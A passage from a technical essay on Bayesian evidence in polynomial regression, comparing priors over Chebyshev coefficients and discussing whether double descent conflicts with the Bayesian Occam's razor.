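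$$\frac{s^2(\boldsymbol\varphi^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}\mathbf{t})^2}{2(1+s^2u)}-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1+s^2u),\qquad u=\boldsymbol\varphi^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}\boldsymbol\varphi$$

The number of coefficients does not appear in this expression. C always includes the noise variance, so the variance in every direction is at least σ², and the expression stays finite even when there are more coefficients than data points.

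How the evidence changes at high degree depends on how the prior variances change with degree. The next table again uses the 20 Chebyshev points and sin(5x). It lists the log evidence relative to the model with no coefficients, averaged over the noise.

| | degree 5 | degree 19 | degree 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log evidence, variance 1 for every T_k | 56.4 | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| log evidence, variance 1/k² for T_k | 56.2 | 55.3 | 55.1 |
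| squared error of posterior mean, variance 1/k² | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

If the prior gives every coefficient the same variance, the evidence keeps falling as the degree grows. At very high degree, the polynomial's values at the 20 inputs are almost independent under this prior, and their variance grows in proportion to the degree, so each tenfold increase in degree lowers the log evidence by about 23. If the prior variances shrink for higher-order coefficients, the evidence levels off, as in Rasmussen and Ghahramani's Fourier example, and so does the test error. With these shrinking variances, degree 50 predicts much better than any of the interpolating fits and about as well as plain least squares at degree 9.

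A prior can also keep the total variance fixed by making each coefficient's variance proportional to 1/M. In the plain Chebyshev basis, as M grows, the model then approaches one in which the targets are independent noise. For Bishop's ten points, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the log evidence tends to at most 9.8, compared with 14.2 for the cubic, so the data are at least about 80 times as probable under the cubic. The fitted curve tends to zero between the points, so this limit does poorly on test error as well as evidence.

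### Whether double descent conflicts with the Bayesian razor

Polson and Sokolov say that a model can have low posterior probability and still predict well. The posterior over models and coefficients is the posterior probability of each degree times the distribution of the coefficients given that degree. The evidence affects the first factor and tends to favour lower degrees. The prior on the coefficients affects the second, and it can give a very high-degree model low risk.

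They also recommend fitting the largest model available, because that fit can be used to compare it with smaller ones. If the priors are consistent, the Bayes factor for the smaller model is the posterior density of the extra coefficients at zero divided by their prior density at zero. We can check this on Bishop's ten points. Under the quartic model, the fourth-degree coefficient has a prior standard deviation of 1, a posterior standard deviation of 0.287 and a posterior mean close to zero. Its density at zero is therefore about 3.5 times higher under the posterior than under the prior, which is the Bayes factor for the cubic found earlier.

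The argument is sound as far as it goes, but their formal definition of Bayesian double descent does not fit it well. They define the risk at each degree as the squared error of the posterior mean, averaged over curves drawn from that degree's own prior, and say that double descent occurs when this risk falls again past the threshold. The risk cannot fall if the variances of the existing coefficients stay fixed, because an extra unknown term only makes the curve harder to estimate. In the two-point example, the risk is 0.04 at degree 0, 0.41 at degree 1 and 0.55 at degree 10. A second descent under this definition needs a prior that tightens as the degree grows.

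The last column of the two-point table suggests that the apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about noise. Using the minimum-norm fit amounts to assuming there is no noise. Under that assumption, the evidence does dip at the threshold, and it is highest at degree 3, beyond it. With a prior variance of 1, the log evidence is then minus half the squared norm of the coefficients, minus half the log determinant of ΦΦᵀ, plus a constant. Belkin and colleagues' version of Occam's razor uses only the norm. The norm never increases with the degree, so this version always favours more coefficients. The determinant term penalises a larger model for the extra data sets it could have fitted.
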